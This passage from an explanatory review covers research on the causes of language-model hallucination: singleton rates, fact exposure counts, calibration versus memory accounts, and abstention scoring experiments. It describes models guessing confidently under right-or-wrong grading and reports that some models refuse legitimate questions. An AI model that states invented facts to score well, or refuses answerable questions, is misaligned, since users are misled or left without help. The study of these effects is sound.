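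But a singleton rate set in this way does not estimate the missing mass, because Good's formula assumes that the examples are random draws from the source. A researcher who selects one compound for each set of elements gets a singleton rate of 100%, no matter how much the database leaves out. So these experiments show how rare examples affect training, but they can't show whether the singleton rate of a natural corpus predicts hallucination.

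In their results, wrong new answers also became more common on questions from the training set. Missing data doesn't explain these errors, because the model had already seen the answers. It must have failed to learn or retain them.

### Counting facts in real training data

Nobody appears to have measured the singleton rate of facts in a large pre-training corpus. The closest studies count mentions of people, places and other entities, which is easier. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports these counts for the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3, a family of open models. As expected, a few entities are mentioned very often and most rarely. But these counts don't give a singleton rate for facts, because a corpus can mention a politician thousands of times without ever giving her birthday.

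Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, roughly counted how often facts from an existing test appeared in English Wikipedia. They searched for sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer, then trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same text. The models answered 26–33% of the test questions correctly when the fact appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and 79–89% when it appeared more often. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but not on the common ones.

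Christoph and colleagues also fitted a formula for the chance of a correct answer about a fact that appears x times:

$$1-\frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

For their best model, α was 0.12. The formula gives 12% for a fact that never appears, 19% for one that appears once, 34% for ten appearances and 49% for a hundred. The 12% includes some lucky guesses, because the model chooses between given answers. By this estimate, a fact seen once is much closer to one never seen than to one the model knows.

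Larger models show a similar pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared saved versions of an OLMo model and found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model recalled it. The relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) looked at wording instead of facts and found that models were on average less likely to hallucinate when answering questions whose word sequences were more common in the training data.

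These correlations come from natural text, where common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. A well-known fact appears in more contexts and alongside more related facts, which may make it easier to learn or guess. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers have to control how often a model sees each fact.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on made-up biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. When they mixed the biographies of 20,000 people into web text, the models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar experiment with invented facts and larger models. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled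 off at around 1,000.

The number of exposures needed to learn a fact also depends on how the model is trained. Lu and Zhang repeated their experiment with 4-bit arithmetic, which uses less compute but is less precise. Loss on web text was only about 2% higher, but the models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. The singleton rate was the same in both cases, so it couldn't have predicted the difference.

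A model can see a fact many times and still not learn it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on made-up biographies mixed with web text in varying proportions. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of them when they made up 30% of the text, but learned about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped at low proportions.

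| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training text | Exposures and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | 42 million | Web text, 7% biographies | 10 to 100 exposures for most learning |
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | 360 million | Text with invented facts added | Accuracy levels off near 1,000 |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | Web text, 20% biographies | Almost nothing learned after 200 |
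| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | Web text, 20% biographies | Almost nothing learned after 3,000 |

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A model that minimises its loss should use each bit of memory where it reduces the loss most. It should therefore favour patterns in web text until the biographies are frequent enough to be worth storing. Because all the biographies are equally frequent, they reach that point together. By this calculation, the frequency needed to learn a fact should fall with model size as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, which means that doubling a model's size roughly halves the frequency needed.

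Seeing a document once does have a small effect on a model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that compared OLMo 2's loss on 4,832 documents shown once during training with its loss on similar documents held back. One exposure lowered the loss by an average of 0.022 nats per token. If that average held for a birthday three tokens long, the true date would become only about 7% more likely, going from 1 in 365 to about 1 in 342. This effect is easy to detect across thousands of documents, but it would do little to help the model answer a question.

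### Facts never seen and facts not retained

The calibrated model that reaches Kalai and Vempala's lower bound memorises all its training data, so it makes errors only about facts missing from that data. Real models evidently also make errors about facts that were in their data, so the singleton rate should underestimate how often they hallucinate.

In the earlier example of ten birthday sentences, an estimated 30% of future sentences will give a birthday not in the data, and another 20% will give one that appeared only once. A calibrated model that learned only the birthdays that appeared more than once would therefore invent dates about 50% of the time, even though the singleton rate is 30%. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum. A model that needs ten exposures to learn a fact could hallucinate far more than that minimum.

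For the same reason, the link between frequency and recall is weak evidence for the calibration account. Both accounts predict that models will do badly on rare facts. They differ on the effect of removing facts from the training data. According to the calibration account, this increases the missing mass and should lead to more hallucination, while according to the memory account, it leaves more room for the remaining facts.

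Gu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with their 410-million-parameter model. When they included all 1.28 million biographies, the model learned almost none of them. When they deleted a random half and let the rest appear more often, its accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography again appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, and accuracy was nearly zero. They tested the model by having it complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", so most of its wrong answers would have been invented facts.

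This result strongly favours the memory account for small models and data of this kind. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns what a model writes unprompted and allows any amount of hallucination above the minimum. It is also weak evidence about models with hundreds of times as many parameters, for which far more facts should be frequent enough to learn.

A model can fail to retain a fact because it has too little memory or because the fact appeared too few times in training. The biographies in Lu and Zhang's web-text experiment contained 120,000 facts. Even at 20 bits each, these would take up 2.4 million bits, while a model with 42 million parameters could hold about 84 million at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Patterns in the web text would use much of that space, but recall improved steadily with more exposures, which suggests that the rarer facts appeared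 too few times. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on each biography about 3,000 times, so too few exposures is a poor explanation for the facts it failed to retain.

Large models often store rare facts but fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the preceding passage of the article. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse, such as naming the band that first played at a given club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, the figure fell to 11–12%.

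Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, and even an obscure Wikipedia article is likely to have been copied across the web. The passages may also have helped the models guess. Still, a wrong answer about a rare fact doesn't show that the fact was missing from the data, or even that the model had failed to store it.

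### The test nobody has run

No published experiment has tested the theorem's bound on a large base model whose training data are fully known. Miao and Kearns used bigram models and small fine-tuned models, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, and Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 short reviews. The studies of large models measure how well the models answer questions, but not how often their unprompted statements are false.

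Researchers could run such a test on models with public training data, such as the OLMo models or *Hubble* (2025), a set of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on up to 500 billion tokens. They could pick one kind of fact, such as birthdays, and find every sentence in the corpus that states one. They could then have the base model write many such sentences and check how many are false. Sorting the errors by how often the person's true birthday appeared in the data would show which errors involve facts the model never saw and which involve facts it saw but did not retain.

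Measuring calibration would be the hardest part. Generative calibration may be impractical to measure, as Kalai and Vempala concede, but the 2025 bound from Kalai and colleagues needs only the calibration gap at one threshold. Repeated documents are another problem, because they distort the singleton rate. Researchers could avoid this by grouping copies together, training a model on part of the corpus, and counting how many of the birthdays in the rest were absent from the training part. That would measure the missing mass without relying on singletons.

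## Can hallucination be removed after pre-training?

Even a decisive test on a base model would not show how far later training can correct its errors. Kalai and colleagues think developers can correct the hallucination that remains after pre-training, but other theorists argue that no amount of training can remove it completely.

### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a program that gives one reply to every question, and the truth as a function that assigns each question one correct reply. They count a model as hallucinating if it gives even one incorrect reply.

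The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We can number all the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and all possible questions the same way. We then define the correct replies so that the one to question 0 differs from model 0's reply, the one to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question.

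The result becomes stronger if the correct reply to question n differs from the replies of every model up to model n. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and all later questions, so it makes infinitely many errors. The list can include every version of a model at every stage of its training, so more data doesn't help. It can also include every program that runs in polynomial time, which covers all existing language models.

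This proof defines the truth specifically to contradict the models, and real questions needn't behave that way. The realistic examples that Xu and colleagues give are failures at hard computations, which have little in common with inventing a birthday. For instance, listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, too many for a polynomial-time model when n is large.

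The theorem also has two exceptions that matter in practice. Under the formal definition, any reply except the correct one, even "I don't know", would be a hallucination. But Xu and colleagues accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they apply the theorem to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. They also say that it doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine, because that model has information about the truth beyond its training examples.

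### Infinitely many errors can be rare

A model that makes infinitely many errors may still rarely give a user a wrong answer. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly makes infinitely many errors, but users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

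Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) formalize this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that a single training method can make the hallucination rate arbitrarily low, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask, if it has enough training examples that are all correct and drawn from the same questions people will later ask. This result and the diagonal argument both hold for the same models.

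The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to any other question. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the program will have stored almost everything that people ask.

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, the formula in the proof gives more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method could do much better without assumptions about how language works. They argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. They don't offer memorisation as a practical remedy.

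The program fails only on questions missing from its data, so its hallucination rate is the missing mass from Kalai and Vempala's theory. The positive result therefore amounts to the missing mass shrinking to zero as the data grow without limit. But this counts an empty reply as a hallucination. If we count that reply as an abstention, the program never hallucinates, even with only ten training examples.

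### A model that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues use almost the same program to show that hallucination is not inevitable. It looks up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood.

This doesn't contradict their lower bound, because the program is a badly calibrated model of text. Suppose a fifth of the birthday questions in the training text are about people missing from the database, and these questions are always followed by a date. The program outputs "I don't know" a fifth of the time, but that response never appears in the text, so the calibration gap δ is 0.2, which is enough to cancel a missing mass of 20%.

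Losing this kind of calibration matters little to someone who wants answers. A base model that guesses a stranger's birthday is right once in 365 times, and the program gives up only that chance. But the program also can't write a letter or answer a question that isn't on its list, so it lacks nearly everything else that makes a language model useful. The counterexample shows that hallucination is avoidable, but not how much a model can do while avoiding it.

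Kalai and colleagues are optimistic that hallucination can be removed after pre-training. Vempala, presenting their work in a December 2025 talk, said there was no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce it to zero.

### Answering only above a stated confidence

A useful model has to decide question by question whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose giving it a confidence threshold, t, for answering. A model has what they call behavioural calibration if it answers when its chance of being right is above t and abstains otherwise.

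Generative calibration compares a model's probabilities with how often the training text makes each statement. Behavioural calibration depends on whether the model's decisions to answer match its chance of being right. A model can therefore lose generative calibration while gaining behavioural calibration. But behavioural calibration still requires a good internal estimate of the chance of being right, and reinforcement learning can damage such estimates, as it did for GPT-4.

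A scoring rule can reward this behaviour. Give one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

$$c-(1-c)L$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

$$c>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

To put the break-even point at t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, so a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

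| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties like these are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty. Without a stated penalty, nobody can say which model is best, because a cautious model and a bold one suit different purposes. They point out, for example, that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

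An auditor can check behavioural calibration by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds. This is much easier than measuring generative calibration.

Recognizing when to abstain can also be easier than answering correctly. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can respond "I don't know", whereas a model with a little Māori has to assess whether that is enough to answer the question.

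Behavioural calibration limits hallucination but does not eliminate it. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, up to a quarter of a model's answers may still be wrong. To avoid all errors, the model would have to answer only when it was certain, and all of those answers would have to be correct.

### Why guessing persists

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. The penalty L for a wrong answer is then zero, so a guess with probability c of being right has an expected score of c, which is never less than the zero for abstaining. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it has a higher expected score than abstaining, but any penalty above 1/364 of a point would make abstaining better.

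Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so admitting ignorance may score lower than inventing an answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

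One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0% would have a perfect calibration score.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading leads models to keep guessing. They think a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing, and would rather change how the main tests are scored.

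The mathematics of the incentive is sound, but nobody has shown how much less models would hallucinate if the leaderboards changed. Developers also don't always let the headline score decide what they release. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's figures from September 2025 put the accuracy of its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini at 22% and that of the older o4-mini at 24%. OpenAI released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy. It was wrong 26% of the time, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

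### Four models under different instructions

In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule changes which methods look worthwhile. In February 2026, they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. A typical question asks in which years a Mexican politician was vice president.

They then added a simple remedy. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The first answer stood if they did, and otherwise the reply became "I don't know". The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the rounded published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

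| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

These hallucination rates come from obscure questions and default settings, so they are weak evidence of how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. All four models now have successors.

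The check removed from a third to two-thirds or more of each model's wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it, though one who also penalized errors would usually keep it. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 percentage points of right answers and 19 of wrong ones, so the check raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. For GPT-5, a penalty of about a quarter of that credit is enough.

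The researchers also ran the test with the scoring rule in the prompt, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They described the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. With a penalty of one point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. Adding the check raised GPT-5's score to 0.30 and Grok 4's to 0.26.

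With the rule in the prompt, the check improved every model's score at every threshold, including zero, where the score is plain accuracy. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stated rules would encourage developers to adopt such methods. At zero, however, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The accuracy gains of one or two points came from that choice, not from abstaining.

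In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They were strongly overconfident by the standard of behavioural calibration.

### What abstention costs

In principle, abstaining loses almost no right answers on facts missing from a model's training data, but it loses many on facts the model has only partly learned. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 60% chance on 30, and the other 20 are about strangers' birthdays. It gets about 66 right and 34 wrong. If it answers only when its chance of being right is above 50%, it skips the birthdays, which cuts the wrong answers to about 14 and loses practically no right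 ones. Raising the threshold to 75% also removes the 30 answers on partly learned facts, which avoids 12 more errors but loses 18 right answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA, once with no instructions about scoring and once with a prompt to make their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
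| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the added answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being made to guess. Its abstentions were therefore well chosen, avoiding almost ten wrong answers for each right one lost. It was also slightly more accurate than o4-mini when both had to guess, so its lower score without instructions came from abstaining more often, not from having less knowledge.

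Claude Opus 4.5 lost more accuracy by abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. If it then answered nearly every question, roughly a quarter of the answers it had withheld would have been correct.

Even so, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong. A model can abstain on most of the questions it can't answer correctly and still make many errors on the questions it does answer.

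### What training to abstain has achieved

GPT-5-mini shows that a post-trained model can abstain often and choose well when to do so. Comparing it with o4-mini doesn't show which part of its training is responsible, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain. A controlled test would post-train two copies of one base model and reward only one of them for abstaining.

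The comparison of Llama 3.1 models by Kirichenko and colleagues comes closer to a clean test of abstention training, because the fine-tuned versions started from the same base models. The fine-tuned versions abstained more often, but they still answered about a third of the questions on which they should have abstained. Fine-tuning to follow instructions also changes many other behaviors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention training either.

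Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback reduces hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A model picks up those errors from its training text, which usually also contains the corrections. Reducing them doesn't show that the same training would stop a model from inventing facts that its data never contained.

Teaching a model more facts can make it hallucinate more. According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. The calibration account may explain the later rise. Every example pairs a question the model can't answer with a confident answer, so log-loss rewards the model for answering such questions confidently. The model may memorise those facts, but it also learns to answer confidently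 when it doesn't know the answer.

By contrast, Guo and Li, in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, expect further fine-tuning on arbitrary facts to help, because the model then devotes more of its memory to those facts. Both effects could be real. The extra memory would reduce errors on facts in the fine-tuning data, while the habit of answering would increase them on all other facts. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure errors on each group of facts and include training examples whose correct reply is "I don't know".

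### What each account predicts about a cure

According to the calibration account, post-training should be able to stop a model from inventing facts missing from its training data, with few right answers lost. If the missing fact is a day of the year, the model gives every candidate date a low probability, so post-training can teach it to abstain when it sees no likely answer. The model then loses only the one guess in 365 that would have been right.

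Under Das and Srivastava's account, hallucination can also be removed, but only if the model makes no new statements about arbitrary facts. "I don't know" is not a factual claim, so a model can give that answer when asked for strangers' birthdays and still make new statements that follow from rules.

The memory account offers the least hope of removing hallucination after pre-training, because no threshold can separate falsehoods from facts with the same score. Guo and Li argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that adjustments made after training can only exchange one kind of error for another, so a model that accepts fewer falsehoods would refuse more questions it could have answered. They cite studies in which models that were allowed to abstain still made confident errors and also refused legitimate questions.

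In the *Nature* experiment's consistency check, the models gave the same wrong answer twice on many questions. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 survived the check, as did about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. If the models had been guessing at random among many possible answers, their two attempts would rarely have matched, and the check would have caught nearly all their errors. The repeated errors are some evidence for the memory account, which predicts them, over a pure form of the calibration account.

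Other explanations are possible. Many SimpleQA questions have fewer plausible answers than a birthday does, the training text may contain the same mistake, and a model may be too lenient when it grades whether its own answers agree. Claude Opus 4.5 had also abstained on a third of the questions before the check, which probably removed the errors that were easiest to catch. Still, a method that relies on the model detecting its own uncertainty would miss these errors, whatever their cause.

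### Where retrieval fits

Many chatbots can search the web or a database before they answer, which is called retrieval. Under each account of hallucination, retrieval should help. Facts in the database don't have to fit in the model's parameters, so the memory limit in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* doesn't apply to them. Retrieval can also supply facts that were missing from the training data, including recent ones. The theorem of Xu and colleagues doesn't cover models that use outside sources of knowledge, and retrieval is one such source.

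Search works well when the answer is easy to look up. According to OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, some models reach almost 100% accuracy on SimpleQA. They presumably used search, since Gemini 3 Pro scored only 71% at default settings.

But retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about right-or-wrong grading also applies to a model that can search, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention. Search also doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. And if nobody has written down a person's birthday, search can't find it, so a model asked for it can avoid hallucinating only by abstaining.
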